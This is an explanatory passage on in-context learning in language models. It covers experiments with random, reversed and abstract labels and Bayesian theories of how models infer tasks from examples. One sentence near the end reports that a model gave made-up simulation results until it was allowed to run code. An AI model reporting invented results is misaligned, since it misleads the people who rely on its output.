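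Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell showed in 2001 that ordinary training can produce a network like this. They trained a recurrent network on many different quadratic functions. At each step, the network received a new input and the correct output for the previous one, and had to predict the new output. The delay kept it from copying the answer. Gradient descent changed the weights during this training, and the researchers then froze them. When they gave the network functions it had not seen, its predictions improved as the examples came in. It learned a new function from far fewer examples than standard training would need.

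The simplest quadratics show why this is possible. A function y = ax² + bx + c has three unknown numbers, and three exact points determine them. If a learner starts with the information that the function is quadratic, it only has to retain enough from the examples to work out a, b and c. A new network trained in the standard way starts without that information. Hochreiter's network had acquired it from all the earlier functions, much as Fei-Fei's system acquired a prior from motorbikes and airplanes. This made the network faster but less general, because nothing in its training prepared it for a very different kind of function.

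This approach did worse than others in two comparisons on images. Vinyals and colleagues reported that a recurrent network with an added memory scored 82.8% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, against 98.1% for matching networks, but the recurrent network lacked the convolutional layers that usually help with images. Finn and colleagues also reported better few-shot classification with MAML than with recurrent networks.

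### From episodes to ordinary text

The GPT-3 paper places its method within this research. Brown and colleagues mention matching networks and MAML, but they consider their method closest to systems that adapt through their activations. They name the work of Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, and RL², a 2016 method that trained a recurrent network on many trial-and-error tasks. Any adaptation GPT-3 makes to a prompt also takes place in its activations. But GPT-3 is a transformer, not a recurrent network, so it can draw directly on every earlier position in its input instead of passing everything forward one step at a time.

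GPT-3 was trained very differently, however. Hochreiter's group chose a family of functions and Vinyals's group built every episode, but nobody divided GPT-3's training text into tasks. Brown and colleagues describe the tasks as implicit in the pretraining data. A web page might contain a list of French words with their translations, or a quiz with the answers filled in. Predicting the next token halfway down such a page is a small few-shot problem, but a great deal of the training text isn't like this.

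In meta-learning experiments, researchers normally keep the test tasks out of training, so they know the system has not practised them. With GPT-3, it's much harder to be sure of this.

The labels differ too. In the Greek example, ψ could just as well have been labeled E and δ labeled A, so a system can answer correctly only by relying on how the examples pair drawings with labels. Labels in ordinary text usually mean something. A language model trained on thousands of reviews can often tell which ones to call "Positive" without any examples in the prompt, so it could answer many few-shot prompts correctly while ignoring how the examples pair reviews with labels.

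## Recognising a task or learning it: experiments with changed labels

Researchers test whether a language model uses the pairing of inputs and labels in its examples by changing the labels and checking whether its answers change.

### Examples as a pointer to a known task

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that it often doesn't, and that the main function of the examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". Translation supports this view, because ten pairs of French and English sentences can't teach anyone French and can only indicate that the user wants a translation.

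If so, a clearer prompt without examples should work just as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, by writing "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Without examples, the new prompt scored 33.3, while the format from the GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. Adding ten examples to the new prompt raised its score only to 33.4, and adding one lowered it to 27.6. Judging by the output, the model had treated the one example as part of a continuing story.

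This is only one task, and it was never very plausible that a model would learn it from the examples. The GPT-3 paper also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for a model of roughly this size, and Reynolds and McDonell could not run a prompt that long. But they showed that a low zero-shot score can come from an unclear prompt, even when the model has the skill.

### Four ways to label the same reviews

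Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned this dispute into two definitions. Task recognition is the ability to identify the task from the example inputs and the labels, without using which input goes with which label. The model then answers from what it acquired in pretraining. Formally, a model that uses only recognition satisfies

P_θ(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = P_θ(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K}).

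On the left, the model has the input-label pairs, while on the right it has the same inputs and labels without knowing which label goes with which input. If the two sides are equal, reassigning the same labels to the inputs in any order won't change the model's answer.

Task learning is the ability to learn a mapping from the pairs that the model did not have from pretraining. A model may use task recognition and task learning at once. Both lead to the same answer when the labels are correct and familiar, so experimenters need labels for which the two lead to different answers. Here are four reviews with four sets of labels, followed by the answer expected from each ability for a new review, "A warm and clever film."

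| Review | Correct | Random | Reversed | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dull, endless two hours." | negative | positive | positive | 1 |
| "I laughed from start to finish." | positive | positive | negative | 0 |
| "The cast is wonderful." | positive | negative | negative | 0 |
| "The plot makes no sense." | negative | negative | positive | 1 |
| *Recognition alone predicts* | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
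| *Learning from the pairs alone predicts* | positive | a guess | negative | 0 |

The first three sets each contain two positives and two negatives, so a model that satisfies the equation must give the same answer to all three. With abstract labels, a model may well recognise that the task is to sort reviews by sentiment, but it can learn that 0 means positive only from the pairs.

Random and reversed labels are easy to confuse, but they test different things. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that with random labels, the experimenter still expects the ordinary answer, whereas with reversed labels, the model should infer the new relationship. Random labels therefore show whether a model can do without the pairing between inputs and labels, but not whether it would follow a consistent rule, because they don't contain one.

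### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the best-known experiment with random labels. They tested six language models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones. To save money, they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. The prompts normally had 16 examples.

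They ran each of six models in two ways and counted these as 12 models. In the direct method, the model computes the probability of each label given the review. In the channel method, it computes the probability of the review given each label and picks the label that makes the review most probable.

Replacing every correct label with one drawn at random from the same set lowered the models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Min and colleagues also tested four combinations of model and task type with every label wrong. Three kept at least 92% of the improvement that correct examples had brought. The fourth was GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on classification. It lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

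The researchers then altered other features of the examples to see which ones the models did need.

| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the correct set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random sentences from an unrelated source as inputs | 3 to 16 points lower, with one exception |
| Random English words as labels, direct method | 5 to 16 points lower than random labels from the correct set |
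| Random English words as labels, channel method | 0 to 2 points lower, sometimes higher |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | close to having no examples, or worse |

Showing the right set of labels helps a model that has to produce a label. The model never has to produce one in the channel method, which is how Min and colleagues explain why the label set mattered so little there. The type of input also matters, perhaps because a model predicts text better after similar text. The format matters too, because a model that has seen a run of reviews, each followed by a label, will put a label after the next review, while a bare list of reviews doesn't lead it to do so.

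One of the six models, MetaICL, was a version of GPT-2 with further training on many few-shot tasks. Random labels lowered its score by less than a point, so the training doesn't seem to have made it better at using the pairs. Min and colleagues suspect that this kind of training encourages a model to rely on whatever is easiest to use, such as the format. Matching networks had no such shortcut, because their labels meant something different in every episode.

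Min and colleagues say that whether the models learned anything from the prompt depends on the definition of learning. Their results suggest that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing which inputs go with which labels, but that they do learn if it includes adjusting to the kind of input, the available labels and the format.

An experiment with random labels does not show that a model is unable to learn a rule from the examples in its prompt. A person who knows what "positive" means, and who sees 16 reviews whose labels are right about half the time, would sensibly conclude that the labeller was careless and go on judging reviews in the usual way. A model that does the same may still be able to learn a consistent rule.

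Another problem is that the average hides large differences between tasks. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found a dataset of hate speech on which GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. They summarised the effect for each dataset by fitting a straight line,

score = β₀ + β₁ s,

where s is the percentage of examples with correct labels. The slope β₁, which they call sensitivity, is the number of points lost for each percentage point of labels that become wrong. Under their settings it was about 0.31 across 17 datasets, so making half of the labels wrong would cost around 15 points. For individual datasets, it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. Many of the low values came from tasks that the models could barely do even with correct labels, where there was little to lose.

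They also measured how much of the benefit of the examples depends on correct labels:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − zero-shot score).

If a model scores 50 without examples, 80 with correctly labelled examples and 74 with randomly labelled ones, random labels remove 6 of the 30 points gained, or 20%. The other 80% of the gain remains without correct pairing of inputs and labels.

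The 80-point difference isn't entirely due to pairing, because the hate speech dataset is unbalanced. If nine out of ten examples are labelled "not hate", reversing the labels makes nine out of ten "hate". A model that favours the most common label will then change its answers without using the pairs. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in the unbalanced datasets, sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for a larger open model, GPT-NeoX, so the pairing did matter on those tasks.

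### Abstract labels

With abstract labels, a model can't succeed by recognition alone. Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and whether one sentence implies or paraphrases another. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, and gave them up to 32 examples.

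Pan and colleagues mainly used digits as abstract labels. They also removed wording that could give the task away, so "The sentiment is" might become "Label:". The models associated "0" with "negative", so the researchers drew a new assignment of digits to classes for every prompt.

With random labels, the scores stayed roughly flat as the models got larger and the number of examples rose, but they were still better than guessing. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT model by about 5.

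With abstract labels, the small models did poorly however many examples they had. The large ones improved steeply with more examples, and with 32 the largest scored well above what they had managed with random labels. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models already did as well with digits as with the correct words. The largest LLaMA model didn't catch up, but it also kept improving. The gains were smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Letters worked about as well as digits, and symbols such as "@" and "#" worked less well.

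Pan and colleagues concluded that even small models can recognise tasks and that this ability grows little with size, while task learning appears in larger models and improves with more examples. This helps explain the results of Min and colleagues, who mostly tested models with up to 13 billion weights on 16 examples. At that scale, models usually perform almost as well with random labels as with correct ones. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two abilities to different attention heads within the network.

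The rising scores with abstract labels are better evidence than the flat scores with random labels. A large model that has started to use the pairs will be misled when their labels are random. As models grow, they could therefore get better at recognising the task but also be misled more by the random labels, which would keep the scores flat. Abstract labels avoid this problem because a model that ignored the pairs would get them right only by chance, so the larger models must have used the pairs.

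Pan and colleagues' experiment shows that large models can attach new labels to inputs, but it can't show that the models acquired a new way of sorting them. In the film reviews, a model that already distinguishes praise from complaint needs only to find out which digit stands for which, and with two possibilities, one clear example is enough. Carey and Bartlett's three-year-olds were in a similar position with "chromium", since they could already see olive green and needed only its name. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their section on limitations, where they write that models may map the patterns in the examples back to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

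Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Most of their experiments with abstract labels used "foo" and "bar", and resembled Pan and colleagues' experiments in both method and results. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, for instance, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored at about chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

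Another experiment in the same paper replaced the text with lists of 16 whole numbers, each between 1 and 1,000. The labels followed a linear rule, based on whether a weighted sum of the numbers was above a threshold. The model saw 16 lists with each label and had to label a new one. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. These labels don't match any everyday concept, so the result is harder to explain as a model recognising a known category under a new name. But the models did much worse than on the language tasks, and a model could achieve some of this improvement over guessing by comparing the new list with the old ones, without finding the rule.

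### Reversed labels

Examples with reversed labels directly contradict the model's prior. Wei and colleagues used 16 examples per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the reversed examples should score below 50%. A model that is right 90% of the time with ordinary labels would be right 10% of the time if it reversed all its answers.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, which means that it followed the reversed examples more than three-quarters of the time. The lowest score for a PaLM model was 31%. The GPT-3 models, even the one with 175 billion weights, fell only to about chance, so the reversed examples lowered their accuracy but didn't make them consistently follow the reversed labels.

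Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. The comparison among OpenAI's models is poor evidence for this, because nobody outside the company knew the size of text-davinci-002, and its training differed from GPT-3's. Wei and colleagues also class the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The three PaLM models are a fairer comparison, since they had the same training data and differed only in size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other models, with and without instruction tuning, and the changed labels again affected the larger ones more.

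Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions, had a mixed effect. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM. But with reversed labels, Flan-PaLM did not fall below chance at any size. Instruction tuning had apparently improved the model's ability to learn from pairs, but had increased its reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more. This isn't true of all instruction-tuned models; text-davinci-002 was an exception.

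The kind of fine-tuning seems to matter. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that the models have to use the pairs. This restored the ability to follow reversed labels to about its level before instruction tuning, or higher. The training included no reversed labels, so the models had learned more generally to rely on the pairs.

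### Private messages

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, made sure that a task was not in the pretraining data by using private messages that two of them had exchanged. They asked models to say who had written each message. The messages had never been public, so no model could have known either person's style.

All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. This counts as task learning by Pan and colleagues' definition. A model might recognise that the task is to tell two writers apart, and it probably has some sense of how writers differ, for example in punctuation or slang. But it can learn which habits belong to which person only from the pairs.

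Kossen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random labels, using nine tasks and open models from the LLaMA and Falcon families. They measured both accuracy and the probability a model gives to the correct label. The probability is more sensitive than accuracy, because a model can become much less certain and still give the right answer. For the largest LLaMA-2 model on film reviews, random labels lowered the average logarithm of this probability by 0.51. A drop of that size would take a probability of 0.90 down to 0.54 without changing the answer.

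By this measure, random labels almost always hurt performance on tasks the model could do. Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. Min's team measured only whether answers were correct, and on some tasks the models may have been close to guessing anyway. The team also mostly used 16 examples and fairly small models, whereas the harm grows with more examples and larger models.

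With reversed labels, the models learned to give the reversed answers more often than chance, even smaller models that Wei and colleagues would have expected to ignore those labels. But they remained much less certain than with correct labels, and their certainty levelled off as examples were added, up to the limit of the context window. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped when it had seen few examples but made no difference after more. With "A" and "B" as labels, the models learned either assignment equally easily. They learned these labels more slowly than correct ones but faster than reversed ones, as you would expect if the prior helped with correct labels and interfered with reversed ones.

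Kossen and colleagues say their results contradict Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override what they learned in pretraining. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as overriding. Wei and colleagues asked whether a model gives the reversed answer most of the time, which some large models do. Kossen and colleagues asked whether a model becomes as confident in the reversed answer as in the ordinary one, and the models they tested did not.

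They also found that when they gave a model equal numbers of correct and reversed examples, its answers leaned towards whichever kind came last. An ideal learner would treat all the examples alike, whatever their order.

### Copying from a similar example

A third way to get the right answer is to find the example most like the new input and copy its label. A model that does this uses the pairs but may not have identified the task. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that similar labelled examples can support classification without any language model, so its experiments include a simple nearest-neighbour program for comparison.

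Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, tried to separate copying from recognition. To tell whether a model had recognised the task, they worked out which words its internal state was closest to at the position of a label. When the prompt paired "France" with "Paris" and "Germany" with "Berlin", "capital" was the closest word in one of the middle layers. It ranked far from the top when they replaced the cities with "bar" and "foo".

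When the models recognised a task, they did much better with one example than with an instruction alone, and further examples added little. Wrong labels did little harm unless they were on an example similar to the new input. In the extreme case, Zhao and colleagues put the test item itself among the examples with the wrong label. A model might see "lime" with the colour "gold" and then have to give the colour of a lime. Smaller models tended to answer "gold", while larger ones tended to rely on their prior knowledge of limes. When the models didn't recognise a task, they copied the label of the similar example, whether it was right or wrong. If no example was similar, they tended to repeat the first example's label.

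This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models were the ones that followed the examples, because the prompts differed. Zhao and colleagues' prompts contained a single wrong label, whereas Wei and colleagues reversed every label. A good learner should treat these cases differently, since one wrong label looks like a mistake and a consistent reversal looks like a convention.

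### Newer models

Several groups have repeated these tests on more recent models, though mostly small ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested reversed labels on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and gave detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly with no examples, 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight reversed ones. It therefore followed the reversed labels on about half of the reviews, much as GPT-3 had a few years earlier.

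Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn reversed labels from a few examples, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper's main measure counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so the reported rate was bound to be zero. The prompts also kept an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which contradicts the reversed examples. Finally, the effect was still growing at the largest number of examples tested. One reversed example lowered sentiment scores by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40, whereas Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples.

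More examples seem to help. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model came to follow reversed labels for financial news, but this took many more examples than getting a model to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that even models with little more than a billion weights could learn reversed labels on some tasks. Some of these were state-space models, which process text differently from transformers, so the ability doesn't depend on one type of network. But prompting doesn't always work. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and found that prompting alone did very badly when "Yes" and "No" were swapped. Fine-tuning did much better, and fine-tuning combined with examples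 in the prompt did best.

Later studies only partly confirm the other label experiments. *Learn to Select* (2025) found that arbitrary and reversed labels can make a substantial difference, "contrary to earlier assumptions". Reversing the labels did less damage in telling subjective sentences from objective ones than in judging sentiment, where the wrong label plainly contradicts the text. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports that, in detecting illicit advertising, 32 examples without labels gave worse results than no examples, which agrees with Min and colleagues. Meaningful labels also beat abstract ones at every number of examples, so Pan and colleagues' finding that digits can work as well as words doesn't hold everywhere.

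Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the finding that random labels have little effect, using six models with up to 8 billion weights, then gave all eight examples in the prompt the same label. The task was to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When every example was labelled "cat", no model got more than 12% of the dogs right. The largest model got 0% right in that case, but 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog". The low scores needn't be a failure of learning, because the rule "always answer cat" fits eight examples that are all labelled "cat".

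Another of Liu's tests is harder to explain in that way. It used five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", as labels and shuffled them, so the examples contained no rule. The models still gave 42% to 67% of the probability to these words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu's explanation is that the models take whatever appears in the label position as the complete list of allowed answers. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels matters, and it means examples can stop a model from giving an answer it would give without them.

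These results are weak evidence about the leading chatbots of late 2026, which are far more capable than the models that Krishna Kumar and Liu tested. Those models also couldn't reason in writing before answering, because Krishna Kumar allowed three tokens for the answer and Liu compared the probabilities of single words. The task is much easier for a model that can first write "these labels seem to be the wrong way round".

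## Examples as evidence about which task is meant

Random labels often do little harm to a model's accuracy, while consistently reversed labels can change its answers. One theory tries to explain both results by treating the examples as evidence about which task the user has in mind. If D stands for the examples in the prompt, x for the new input, y for a possible answer and h for a possible task, the theory holds that

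P(y | D, x) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) P(h | D).

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions for each possible task, weighted by the task's probability given the examples. Bayes' rule gives that probability, as it did for the word "fep" and the photographs of faces. P(h | D) is proportional to P(D | h), the probability that task h would produce these examples, times the prior P(h), which a language model would get from pretraining. The theory requires only that the network's predictions match this average, not that the network contain a list of tasks or compute the sum, which is why researchers call this implicit Bayesian inference.

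### Squaring, tripling or adding six

Suppose a prompt contains one example, "3 gives 9", and then the question "What does 5 give?" Squaring, tripling and adding six all turn 3 into 9. Assume the learner considers only these three rules, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rule | Prior | After "3 gives 9" | After "4 gives 12" as well | Answer for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 |
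| Tripling | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 15 |
| Adding six | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 11 |

The first example doesn't change the probabilities, because all three rules fit it equally well. The learner therefore gives 25 a probability of 0.5, 15 a probability of 0.3 and 11 a probability of 0.2. If it has to choose one answer, it will choose 25. The second example rules out squaring, which would give 16, and adding six, which would give 10. Only tripling is left, so the answer is now 15.

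A single example, such as 3 → 9, cannot determine the rule by itself, because infinitely many rules fit it. A learner with a prior probability of 0.99 for squaring would seem to have learned squaring from this example, but it would have had nearly all of its confidence beforehand.

Two examples don't settle the rule either. The formula x² − 4x + 12 also turns 3 into 9 and 4 into 12, but it turns 5 into 17. Our learner is certain of tripling only because it gave this formula a prior of zero, which no example can raise. If the next example is "5 gives 17", none of its three rules fits, and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. A learner that allowed for occasional mistakes in the examples would treat 17 as one and go on tripling.

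### Text from a mixture of hidden Markov models

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that models learn to infer a task from examples because they are trained to predict the next token in documents whose parts follow a consistent pattern. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while other documents follow other patterns. To predict the later parts of a document well, a model has to work out from the earlier parts what kind of document it is. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" gives the same kind of evidence, which makes "Polish" the likely continuation of "Marie Curie was".

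Xie and colleagues made this precise with hidden Markov models. Such a model generates text by moving through hidden states, each of which produces a token. The next state depends only on the current one. A "concept", θ, fixes the probabilities of moving between states. To generate a document, one draws a concept from a prior and uses it throughout. The pretraining text is thus a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each concept.

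Few-shot prompts don't look like these documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump could mislead the model about the concept. The main theorem states when the examples will win out anyway. Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt and k the number of tokens in each example. For every rival concept θ, it must be true that

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, with j running from 1 to k.

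KLⱼ measures how strongly, on average, the token at position j favours the true concept over the rival. The two terms on the right are upper limits on how misleading the joins between examples can be. If the condition holds, the odds against every rival grow exponentially with the number of examples. As that number goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the best answer someone who knew the concept could give.

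The theorem needs several other assumptions:

- The true concept must be among those in the pretraining text.
- The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not be much more likely under one concept than another.
- Examples must begin roughly as text normally does after a separator.
- No step in the prompt can be impossible under the true concept.

It also assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly. The proof is therefore about the text and does not depend on how a transformer works.

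Assuming an infinite number of examples fits few-shot prompting poorly. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proves a result for finite numbers of examples, a broader class of mixtures and imperfect pretraining. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the required accuracy and reliability increase, but it can still be far more than a few. The proof also requires every task to have a prior probability above some fixed minimum.

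### Results on the synthetic text

Xie and colleagues then built GINC, a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. The tokens are meaningless strings of letters, so a network can't use outside knowledge. They trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next token, and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. The networks had not been trained on prompts of this kind, but their accuracy rose with the number of examples and with the length of each one.

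They also changed the training text to find out what mattered. Networks trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples. Neither did networks trained on text with random transitions, which contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no concepts. The networks also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as expected if those concepts had a prior of zero.

GINC also reproduced some oddities of real models. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, a few examples gave worse results than none, and adding more made up the loss, as happened with GPT-3 on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural joins between examples lower accuracy until there is enough evidence to outweigh them.

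One result fits the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, an LSTM was right 95.8% of the time and a 12-layer transformer 81.2%, although the two predicted ordinary GINC documents about equally well. If only the pretraining text mattered, they should have done about equally well on the prompts too. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do better because they resemble hidden Markov models.

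### What the theory predicts for wrong labels

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab applies the theory to Min and colleagues' experiment with random labels. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", points to sentiment classification even if the labels are wrong. The inputs, the set of labels and the format are all evidence for the task. Random labels remove only the evidence from how inputs are paired with labels, and add some noise.

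The theory also explains why reversed labels should have a different effect. Suppose a model assigns probability to two tasks, ordinary labelling and reversed labelling, each with a 5% error rate. Each correctly labelled review favours ordinary labelling by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, and each wrongly labelled one favours reversed labelling by the same factor. If half of the labels are wrong, the factors cancel out, leaving only the prior, and the model gives its ordinary answers. If all of them are wrong, the factors multiply, so five reversed labels favour reversal by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million to 1. That would outweigh a prior of a million to one against reversal.

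Real models change their answers much less readily than the simple calculation predicts. Kossen and colleagues found that certainty in the reversed answer levelled off as they added examples, and that the last examples had the most influence. Neither result fits the calculation. Kossen and colleagues also found that models became less certain of the ordinary answer after many random labels. This does fit, at least if the model also allows for a careless labeller, because the theory is about predicting the next label in the text, whether or not that label is true.

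### Checking the predictions for consistency

It's hard to test the theory on a real language model because nobody knows its prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that Bayesian predictions must have whatever the prior. Their test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. If Zᵢ is the i-th result, then for every k,

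P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ).

Under the martingale property, a model's predictions should stay the same on average as it generates more data itself. For example, suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next one. If it then generates 25 more flips, and does this many times, the 25th flip should be heads in 70% of the runs on average. If the share drifts to 80%, the model has changed its prediction because of flips it made up.

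Falck and colleagues tested the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on coin flips, and some of these models on other data. Given 50 real flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than it should have. Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis.

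The test falsified an exact version of the Bayesian theory, in which the model treats the data as independent draws, but it doesn't rule out every version. In Xie and colleagues' mixture, the order of the tokens matters, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor of that text could fail the test. A language model might likewise give some probability to the list of flips being something other than a record of independent flips. But this defence is weak if the model is supposed to have recognised the task, because anyone who recognises coin flips knows that their order doesn't matter.

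Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that the useful question is how much the inconsistency costs. They accept that reordering the examples changes the predictions. To price it, they use the logarithm of the probability given to what comes next, measured in bits. Predicting a fair coin costs one bit per flip at best. With 256 earlier results in the prompt, an open model with seven billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B, paid only 0.020 bits more per prediction than a Bayesian calculation on sequences of two symbols. Its 14-billion-weight version paid 0.011 bits more. (Both figures include a 1% share of uniform guessing that the researchers mixed in.)

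A model can come this close after 256 results without being Bayesian, because counting how often each symbol has appeared gives nearly the same prediction. Chlon and colleagues therefore also tested short prompts. With four results and four possible symbols, the models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies, mainly because the models left some probability for symbols that hadn't appeared. But their predictions were about as close to those of a standard fix that adds one to every count. That fix is itself Bayesian, with a prior that treats all sets of frequencies as equally likely. The result shows that the models avoid overconfident predictions when they have little data, at least on very simple sequences.

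Chlon and colleagues also traced the effect of order to the information a model has about each token's position. They trained small transformers, some with this information and some without it, from scratch on random sequences. Reordering a sequence changed the predictions only when the network had the position information. Language models need it because word order matters in almost everything else they process.

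### Priors, forgetting and written reasoning

Other researchers have tried to identify which part of the calculation goes wrong. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models start with biased expectations, or priors, about coins but update them broadly as Bayes' rule requires. They attribute most of the remaining error to the priors. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) also found a fault in the updating, because models gave evidence less influence the older it was. If an observation's influence falls by a tenth with each step back, one ten steps back has about a third as much influence as the latest. This would help explain why Kossen and colleagues' models leaned towards the last examples. However, Zhang and colleagues used dice and other sources whose probabilities changed over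 time, where some forgetting makes sense.

The errors also vary with model size. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw up to 100 flips of a biased coin. Their estimates generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. On medical datasets, *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) estimated what a model's predictions implied before and after it saw the data, and found that the change matched Bayes' rule only some of the time.

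Models do far better when they can reason in writing first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins and told the models the prior probability of each family and how likely each laboratory result was. The models chose experiments, saw the results and then stated the probability of each family. Without reasoning, all five models gave the right family a final probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a program applying Bayes' rule did. With reasoning, one, Gemma-4-31B, matched the program. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported made-up simulation results until the researchers let it run code. It then matched the program too.

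But the reasoning models wrote out Bayes' rule and applied it to numbers in the prompt, which is a different ability from the one Xie and colleagues were trying to explain. A model that labels a film review straight after a few examples does so without writing out any calculation, and it has to get its prior from pretraining.

### What a broad prior would mean

Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in their setting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". But if the prior covers enough rules, including rules that never appeared in training, identifying a rule may be no different from learning one.

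Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, consider a learner that allows for only two kinds of coin, with a 0.3 or 0.6 probability of heads, and is then given a fair one. If the two kinds start out equally likely, then after ten flips with five heads the odds favour 0.6 by about two to one, and the averaged prediction is 0.498, almost exactly right. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds are about 800 to one and the prediction is 0.60. More data makes the prediction worse because the learner puts more and more weight on 0.6, the closer of its two options to the true probability.

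Now give the learner a different prior, in which every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n flips with r heads, Bayes' rule gives a prediction of

(r + 1) / (n + 2).

This is 0.5 after 50 heads in 100 flips, and it will come close to the truth for any coin if there are enough flips. Both learners use the same formula and differ only in their priors. The first chooses from a list of known coins, while the second estimates a coin's bias from data.

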